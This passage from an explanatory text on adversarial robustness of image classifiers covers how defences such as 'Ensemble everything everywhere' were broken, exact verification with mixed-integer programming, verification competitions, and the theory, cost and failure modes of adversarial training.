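### A recent case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence with this kind of design. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers score every label. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these scores and uses the third-highest one for each label, so an attack that raises a label's score at only one or two layers can't determine the answer.

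The designers reported that, without adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also showed that an unlimited attack targeting "cat" produced cat-like features when it started from a blank image. Researchers had seen this before in networks that really were robust, so it suggested that the gradients were useful.

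In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the input space and found it full of tall spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, but it still had a significant local minimum that could trap a search.

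They also tested the original attack on a problem with a known answer, by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misclassified point nearby. The attack found such a point in only 60% of these tests, so it was too weak to establish that the defence was robust.

The team then built a stronger attack one step at a time. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs on 100 test images, at the standard radius of 8/255. Each PGD row adds a change to the attack in the row above.

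| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + attack a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a substitute network that used a plain average of the layers' scores. Most of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the real defence. A separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein used APGD with similar changes and measured robust accuracies of 13.8% and 15.9%. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks failed on it gave 10.9% and 13.6%. A sample of 100 images leaves an uncertainty of several points, which is small compared with a fall from 62% to 11%.

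The attacks contained no new ideas, and Zhang and colleagues regard careless evaluation as the main problem with new defences. Fort found a bug in the attack from an earlier version of their own report. The attack ran in stages and measured the perturbation limit at each stage from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. The corrected attack saves its images to a file, and a separate program checks them against the original defence. A measured robust accuracy can therefore rise later if someone finds that the attack exceeded the perturbation limit.

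### Evaluations since 2025

In the 2025 position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues write that robustness to small l_p perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. The paper is an argument rather than a survey of evaluations. Two of its four authors have spent years breaking defences, so they know the failures particularly well.

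Language models could make adaptive attacks easier to develop. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can write a program that produces adversarial examples when given a defence's description and code. It includes 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences succeeded on 21% of them and on 54% of the exercises.

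Agents did not do much better when their instructions included a published attack on the defence. These results date from March 2025, and language models have become far better at programming since, so the percentages are probably out of date. Even at the time, an agent's failure to break a defence was no evidence that the defence worked.

Building the benchmark revealed another obstacle to re-testing. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that proposed different defences and had public code, but after a few hours on each, they could run the code from only 46. They attribute most of the failures to outdated software libraries and missing instructions, not to errors by the original researchers. Still, researchers can't check a defence's robustness with a better attack until they can run it.

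### Deciding exactly whether a ball contains an error

A complete verifier, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example in the ball or proves that there is none. It can therefore measure how many errors an attack misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents such a verifier for networks with ReLU activations.

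The question for the verifier is whether some input in the l_infinity box gives a wrong label a higher score than the correct one. Apart from the ReLUs, every part of this question is linear. Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output, and suppose that z stays between l and u over the whole box, with l below zero and u above. A switch b, which must be 0 or 1, makes the ReLU linear too:

$$h \ge z,\quad h \ge 0,\quad h \le u\,b,\quad h \le z - l\,(1-b)$$

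These conditions encode the ReLU exactly. When b = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, and when b = 1, they force h = z and z ≥ 0.

The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear problem that it can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, the box contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. It stops when it has found a real adversarial example or ruled out every case.

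Many ReLUs need no switch, because their input has the same sign everywhere in the box. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 per image needed a switch. For over 95% of images, the solver finished without fixing any switches.

### How many errors PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with PGD on several networks that had undergone some form of robust training. The columns for PGD and the exact search give the share of test images for which each method found an error in the ball, including images the network misclassified before the attack. The next column excludes those misclassified images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed. The times are averages per image on eight processor cores.

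| Network | ReLUs | ε | PGD | Exact search | Missed by PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 400 | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% | 7.3 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% | 5.1 s |
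| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% | 15.2 s |

The four MNIST convolutional rows describe separate networks, each trained for the radius shown. The CIFAR-10 row gives a range because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of the images. That network also misclassified 72.93% of the images before any attack, which left few correctly classified images for PGD to attack.

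The differences are small as shares of all test images, but for the network trained at ε = 0.4, PGD missed 43% of the correctly classified images that had an error within the ball. Anyone relying on PGD would have wrongly called these images robust.

PGD mostly missed errors near the edge of the ball. When the nearest error was close to the image, PGD nearly always succeeded from one random start, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that when the nearest error is closer, more starting points usually lead to some error. They also warn that a network could appear robust to PGD if training moved its errors out to just inside the edge of the ball.

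More restarts or AutoAttack would probably find some of the missed errors. These networks were also trained to resist attacks at the radius where PGD searched, so the results don't apply to ordinary networks.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how much larger an attack's perturbation is than the smallest one possible. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, using ten images and all nine wrong labels for each. Starting from each perturbation the attack found, they used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to find the size of the smallest perturbation to within 0.001.

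Under l_infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible ones 0.038. The smallest perturbation was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's per search, but in many cases it was 30% to 40% smaller. The attack had stopped at a local minimum. The attack found the smallest perturbation if it first took a small step towards it, but small steps in random directions didn't help much.

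If an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 12%, the error doesn't affect the result when that example is well inside the ball, because the attack still finds one within the ball. But if the nearest one is at 0.095 and the attack finds one at 0.106, an evaluation at ε = 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that attacks miss adversarial examples near the edge of the ball.

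The team repeated the comparison on an adversarially trained version of the network, where Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 searches. The attack's average gap was again about 12%. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165. So on this tiny network, the nearest errors had moved further away on average, and the improvement did not come from gradient masking. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest error was closer than before, by 12.8% on average.

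### Verification competitions

Research teams enter tools for complete verification in a regular competition, VNN-COMP, where the organisers run them on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In the 2026 ranking, α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools. It computes fast bounds on the network's output and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

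The benchmarks have grown beyond handwritten digits, and in 2026 they included networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as well as a vision transformer. Each benchmark still allows only six hours in total, or 3.6 minutes per question for a set of 100. A tool that runs out of time earns no points and leaves the question open. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

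*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with earlier rules, which accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region. One tool could therefore prove that the region contained no errors while another received credit for finding one. The 2026 rules required a counterexample's input to lie strictly within the region.

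Rounding in the network's own arithmetic is harder to deal with. Two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different scores, which can change the label near the decision boundary. The organisers awarded full points if the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but they did not penalise a tool for claiming a proof in such a case. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that extremely close cases still depend on the software. Even a complete verifier's proof therefore applies only to an idealised network, unless the verifier accounts for rounding in the real one.

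### What the worst case implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If someone has an adversarial example from the ball, one run of the network is enough to confirm the error. But no known method can efficiently determine whether the ball contains one for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

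A ReLU network is hard to verify in the worst case because it can encode a logic puzzle. If p and q are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) computes the logical "or", since it is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from enough such pieces can be made to mislabel only the inputs that solve a given puzzle. Finding an adversarial example then means solving the puzzle, and proving that there is none means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

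The obvious way to prove that an image is safe is to check both states of every ReLU. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. With 300 ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into separate cases and often avoids it. Its worst case is still exponential, but Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

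NP-completeness describes the hardest possible networks, so a particular trained network may still be easy to attack, and a large one may be easy to verify. One gradient step is often enough to fool an ordinary network. Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 15 seconds per image on the network with 107,496 ReLUs, but on another with only 500, it took 312 seconds on average and ran out of time on 16% of the images. The larger network even had more ReLUs that might change state within the ball, about 1,900 per image against 300. However, the solver could rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels early on the larger network and none on the smaller one, which probably explains part of the difference in time.

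Unless every NP problem has an efficient solution, no efficient attack can be guaranteed to find an error in every ReLU network that has one. Cryptographic constructions also show that, under standard assumptions, a classifier can have adversarial examples that no efficient search will find.

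## Adversarial training, which repeats the search at every step

Adversarial training only needs a search that usually works on the network being trained, rather than on every possible network. It repeats that search for every image before each weight update.

### One training step

With PGD as the search, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images, say 128.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD from a random point in the ball around each image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two grey levels each.
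3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the points PGD found, average it over the batch, and move the weights a small step against it.
4. Discard the points and draw the next batch.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary training. Each perturbed image keeps the label of its original and is used for training whether or not it fools the network. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starting points per image, because each image gets a new starting point the next time it is used.

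Some versions also train on the unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the loss on the image and the loss on its FGSM example. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's predictions differ between the image and the perturbed image found by the search.

### Why stored points go stale

Stored adversarial examples can become outdated as the weights change, although finding them only once would take much less computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128, training changes the weights 391 times before it returns to the same image. Each change can fix the error at a stored point and create another elsewhere in the ball.

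Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD examples made on different networks:

| Network used to make the examples | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| Second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 50.0% |

The same attack reduced an ordinarily trained network to 4.1% accuracy. The adversarial examples computed against that network had almost no effect on the adversarially trained network, although new ones computed against the adversarially trained network fooled it on many images. This comparison exaggerates how much effectiveness an adversarial example loses in one epoch (one pass through the training images), because these two networks differ far more than one network does from itself an epoch earlier.

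Old examples were more effective in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made using the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when fresh examples were made using the trained network itself. But the fresh examples came from a single FGSM step, which misses many errors on adversarially trained networks, so the result is weak evidence of how well old examples compare with those from a stronger search.

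### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the points from the search as fixed, although the worst point in a ball moves when the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that training on FGSM examples cannot account for this movement, because the sign function's slope is zero almost everywhere. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, shows that training does not need to account for it if the search finds the true maximum.

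Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball around an image x:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

If the loss changes smoothly with the weights and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient that step 3 computes. It has no term for the movement of the worst point because the loss is flat there, at least in the directions the ball allows, so a small movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

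In a simple example, a network has one weight θ, the input has one pixel, and the loss is 5 + θδ − δ²/2, where the perturbation δ is between −2 and 2. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1. With δ fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is δ, so step 3 computes a slope of 1. The worst-case loss is 5 + θ²/2 for weights near 1, and its slope at θ = 1 is also 1.

Now suppose the search stops at δ = −0.5. Step 3 computes a slope of −0.5 and raises θ, which lowers the loss at that δ but raises the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that such updates can mislead training when the search stops far below the maximum, and notes that most people stop early anyway.

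Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima, but argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. An update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, which is a much weaker claim than making progress against an attacker who can use the whole ball.

### When the update fails even after an exact search

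Several points in a ball can share the highest loss. In that case, Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes when the weights move in a direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta,h)=\max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The maximum is taken over all the points that tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them reduces the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient increases it. When points tie, the worst-case loss can have a kink and rise in both directions, as the absolute value does at zero.

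Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to that conclusion. In a simple case of the problem, a network has two weights, a and b, both zero, and the two worst points have losses 1 + 2a + b and 1 − 3a + b. The gradient at the first point is (2, 1), so a step against it with learning rate 0.1 gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The first loss falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second rises from 1 to 1.5. A smaller learning rate would shrink the increase but not remove it. Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

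Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties seem common, since PGD runs from different starting points tend to reach similar losses at widely separated points. If one point has a slightly higher loss than another, the theorem guarantees progress for a small enough step, but the steps in actual training may be too large for that guarantee to apply.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the problem to training on a single adversarial example per input. Latorre and colleagues proposed using several and looking for an update that reduces the loss at all of them. On CIFAR-10, this made training more stable and increased robustness faster early on. But standard PGD training still gave better results for networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values inside a network. The team said current theory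 cannot explain why.

Training can also cycle. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, with value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 2. If the weight on the feature is positive, the attack moves cats to −1 and dogs to 1. Retraining fully on these points makes the weight negative. The attack then moves cats to 3 and dogs to −3. Retraining makes the weight positive again, though a weight of zero would end the cycle.

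*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that alternating between the best attack and the best classifier may never converge, even for a linear classifier and even though a stable, robust solution exists in the paper's model. Ordinary adversarial training takes small steps instead of fully retraining the classifier each time, which should reduce the oscillation, but it also failed to converge in the paper's experiments.

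Maximizing the cross-entropy can also miss an error that exists in the ball. Suppose there are three labels, and at one point in the ball the model gives the correct label probability 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The model classifies this point correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct label probability 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50, so it misclassifies the point even though the cross-entropy is only 0.80. If the first point has the highest cross-entropy in the ball, a search that finds the exact maximum will return that point and miss the error.

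Robey, Latorre and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2024) that this mismatch undermines the usual method. Their attack maximises the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's, while they still train the weights to minimise cross-entropy.

Despite these problems, the loss on fresh PGD examples fell steadily throughout training in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. This is good evidence that the updates work against PGD in practice, but it does not prove that the worst-case loss also fell, because PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss.

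### Why noise is no substitute

Replacing PGD with random noise would remove almost all the computation the search requires, but the two types of noise that Goodfellow and colleagues tried on handwritten digits gave essentially no protection against FGSM.

Training with noise that moved every pixel up or down by the full ε, with random signs, left an error rate of 86.2%. Each noisy image was at a corner of the l_infinity box, as an FGSM example usually is, and differed from that example only in its signs. Training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel left an error rate of 90.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a way of picking out the few noisy images that are hard to classify.

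Sutton and colleagues trained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks with much larger noise, drawing new noise each time an image appeared. The table gives averages over the test sets of nine pairs of classes. The attack is the same search along the gradient that the team used on networks trained without noise.

| Noise added to each value | Typical l_2 length of noise | Accuracy | Attack works | Average length of successful attack |
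|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Up to ±0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Up to ±1.0 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Even the largest noise barely changed the attack's success rate, and it lowered accuracy by nine points. Noise drawn from a ball with the same typical length gave similar results.

If the boundary is flat, training on random noise does little to move it further from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 dimensions, so noise of length 3.2 moves the image towards the boundary with a standard deviation of only 3.2/√3072, or 0.058. A boundary 0.23 away is four standard deviations out, and the noise crosses it about three times in 100,000.

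By the same reasoning, larger noise should push the boundary further out, and the average successful perturbation did get larger as the noise grew from ±0.1 to ±1.0. But Sutton and colleagues point to another possible cause. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network misclassifies many of them before any attack, which removes them from the average.

The smallest noise made successful attacks shorter than without noise. The errors may have moved closer, or the gradient may have pointed more directly at them, but in either case the network was easier to attack. The noise and attacks were much larger than the standard ball allows, so the figures are not robust accuracies at 8/255.

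### What the search costs

If adversarial training uses each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images 200 times and takes 10 search steps each time, it computes 100 million gradients for the search and 10 million to update the weights. Ordinary training computes only the 10 million for the weights, so adversarial training computes 11 times as many gradients.

Computing time increases somewhat less, because the search needs no gradients for the weights. If a forward pass, the gradients for the layers and the gradients for the weights each take one unit of time, an ordinary update takes three units and a search step takes two. Ten search steps and an update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times as long as ordinary training. TRADES also processes the original image, which brings the total to about nine times. Bartoldson and colleagues also give a factor of nine for training with a 10-step attack.

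A backward pass can compute gradients for the weights and the pixels together, but standard adversarial training uses only one set from each pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) saves time by using both. It trains on the same batch several times in a row and updates the perturbation and the weights after every pass. With eight repeats per batch and 25 epochs instead of 200, it computes 10 million gradients, the same number as ordinary non-adversarial training.

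Each change to the perturbation uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, so the perturbation is always slightly out of date. The repeats also give the search only eight steps per visit to a minibatch, each on a different version of the network. Even so, the reported robustness was comparable to that of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) saves time by computing the slopes through the later layers once and reusing them for several changes to the perturbation. This is possible because the perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. The team reported similar robustness in about a quarter to a fifth of the time. The reused slopes become less accurate as the perturbation moves away from where the method computed them. Searching with a single step saves the most time, but training can then collapse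 suddenly.

### What adversarial training achieves

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD training to raise accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 45.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3% for the same network design. A version a tenth as wide reached 43.7% under attack and 79.4% on unaltered images. On handwritten digits, PGD training made the smallest networks give the same answer for every image, although they could learn the digits through ordinary training. A robust decision boundary has to keep the whole ball around each image on the correct side, and a small network may not be able to represent such a boundary.

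The table shows the most robust networks in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench. The attack is AutoAttack in every case.

| Images | Norm and radius | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l_infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l_infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

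The ImageNet radius is half the usual CIFAR-10 radius, so the two robust accuracies don't measure the same thing. RobustBench has no l_2 ranking for ImageNet.

Robust networks still make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks for the l_infinity setting with ordinary networks of the same design, and the robust ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. The ImageNet networks were 8.5 points less accurate. These are comparisons with published results, so training differences other than the adversarial examples may account for part of the gap.

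All four networks in the table use MeanSparse, a step that Amini and colleagues (2024) add after adversarial training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average, so small variations have no effect. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse added 1.57 points to the 73.71% robust accuracy of a network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues. Because the step ignores small variations, its gradient is zero for them, which is a known cause of gradient masking. An attack designed for MeanSparse would therefore test this gain better than AutoAttack alone.

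### Data, computing power and the limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, 6,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set contains. Using each image just once with a 10-step search would require about 3.3 billion gradients. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a great deal for a network that sorts 32 × 32-pixel photographs into ten classes. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model with 6.7 billion weights on a trillion words and word fragments takes around 40 times as many operations.

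To find out how robustness depends on scale, the team trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. The team let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real ones.

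Extra computing power was best used mostly to enlarge the network when the images were poor, but to enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate when they were good. Earlier leading networks had not followed this balance. By following it, the team matched the previous best robust accuracy with 20% less computation in training and 70% less at inference.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about the team's estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available, even with unlimited perfect data. The prediction extrapolates to a billion times the computation used for the team's best network, so the level of the plateau is very uncertain. The slow improvement at current scales is a firmer result. Bartoldson and colleagues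 conclude that further progress needs better training methods and network designs.

### Failures of search and failures of generalisation

Adversarial training searches only around the training images, and a network can be robust there without being robust around new ones. Better search cannot fix this. Attacks on the training images and the test images help to tell the possible failures apart:

| Attack from training, on training images | Stronger attack, on training images | Stronger attack, on test images | Likely failure |
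|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Many errors | Many errors | The search in training missed errors |
| Few errors | Few errors | Many errors | Robustness did not generalise |
| Many errors | Many errors | Many errors | The network was too small, or the updates worked badly |

A network can show more than one of these failures, and a strong attack may still miss errors of its own.

Generalisation is often the larger problem. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images continued to rise. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several image datasets, under both l_infinity and l_2 perturbations. Stopping training near the peak matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods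 proposed since PGD training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the error rate on adversarial examples made from held-out images to decide when to stop training. The ordinary error rate had levelled off by then, but the adversarial one was still changing. Robey and colleagues reported that using different objectives for the attack and for training the weights avoids robust overfitting and achieves robustness similar to that of standard adversarial training.

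Robustness can require more data than ordinary accuracy even when both are easy to achieve in principle. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Suppose the average image of one class has 3,072 values, each either 1 or −1, and the average of the other class is its negative. Every image is its class average plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 in each value.

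A linear classifier can use a single training image as its weights, with the signs flipped if the image comes from the second class. It classifies about 99.99% of new images correctly because the errors in the weights mostly cancel in the weighted sum. An l_infinity attack can make all of those errors push the sum toward the wrong class. With ε = 0.5, accuracy under attack is only about 2%. Averaging ten training images removes enough noise from the weights to raise it above 99.9%.

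Needing ten images instead of one is a small increase, but the gap widens with the dimension n. In the model Schmidt and colleagues studied, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√n. They proved that no learning method can do much better. Real images don't follow this model, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many more photographs a network needs.

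The gains from synthetic data suggest that a shortage of examples was a large part of the problem on CIFAR-10. In most of their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues used each synthetic image only once, so the model had little opportunity to memorise the balls around particular images.

They also found that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was typically only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, so a plain gradient search finds nearly all the errors that AutoAttack finds on these networks. Most of the remaining known errors seem to persist because the networks have a limited ability to fit and generalise, not because the errors are especially hard to find. The comparison does not measure errors that both attacks miss.

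### The space between the balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell modelled images as points on a thin surface in a much larger space. They also proved that training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently. If the images of one class lie along a straight line in 3,072 dimensions, a robust classifier must correctly classify every point within a distance ε of that line.

If training images are placed ε apart along the line, the l_2 balls of radius ε around them cover the whole line and overlap heavily, but they fill at most 4.5% of the tube. This is because nearly all of the tube's volume in high dimensions lies close to its wall, and each ball reaches the wall only directly beside its centre. A classifier that is correct throughout every ball can therefore still be wrong in most of the tube.

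The proof shows that perfect training on the balls cannot rule out errors in the gaps without a very large number of training images. Such errors are possible but not certain, because a real network may well extend its correct answers from the balls into the gaps.

*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence of such weak spots. Adversarially trained networks were easier to attack on test images that lay farther from the training data, as measured by the network's internal features. The team could also create weak spots by slightly reducing the contrast of an image and shifting its brightness. The networks still classified the changed images correctly, but small perturbations fooled them much more often. People could easily recognise the changed images, and a camera could produce similar ones by accident.

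### Other radii and other norms

A network that is robust throughout a ball is also robust in every smaller ball inside it, but the training objective does not include perturbations outside the ball. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack was the same or higher at radii below the one used in training. For handwritten digits, it dropped sharply just above that radius.

Balls of different norms overlap only partly. The largest l_2 ball inside the l_infinity box of radius 8/255 also has radius 8/255, or 0.031, which is about a sixteenth of the standard l_2 radius of 0.5. An l_2 attack with radius 0.5 can change one colour value by 127 grey levels if it changes nothing else, and training in the l_infinity box never includes such a change.

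Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit network, trained only for l_infinity, still had quite good accuracy under l_2 attacks of length 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people. Part of this apparent robustness came from the network's first layer, which used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which ignored pixels below a certain brightness. This protects dark pixels from small changes, but it also gives them zero gradient, so a gradient attack gets no indication of what a larger change would do. Schott, Rauber and colleagues later attacked the network with a wider range of methods in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018) and found it highly vulnerable to l_2 perturbations.

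*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench networks from the CIFAR-10 l_infinity ranking with l_1 and l_2 attacks as well as l_infinity attacks. It argues that testing with several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing with one norm misses.

Training can include several norms at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) modifies PGD so that each iteration tries the steepest step for l_infinity, l_2 and l_1 and keeps whichever raises the loss most. Training then updates the weights on the worst point found under any of the three norms. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for some data no single decision boundary can be as robust as possible under every norm, so a network that has to resist all three may give up some robustness under each.

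## Catastrophic overfitting to a one-step search

By the earlier count, replacing ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step cuts the time for each weight update from 23 units to 5. Researchers had tried this since 2014, but their networks often ended training with no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that such networks become robust at first and then suddenly lose their robustness. They named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

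### The collapse

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good search, since the average loss that PGD found had never been more than 1.05 times the loss that FGSM found.

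Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the fall in robust accuracy took 75 batches, about a fifth of one pass through the training images. In a run with checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between consecutive checkpoints, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one, and those with the smallest margins tended to fail first.

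Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Wong and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD drop to 0% on the training images too, because the network had overfitted to the one-step attack used in training.

Wong and colleagues also found that the starting point and length of the step determine whether the collapse happens. They trained for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255, attacked with 50 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts, and averaged the results over three runs.

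| Where the FGSM step starts | Step size | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The image itself, training stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| The perturbation left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| A random point in the ball | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point in the ball | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
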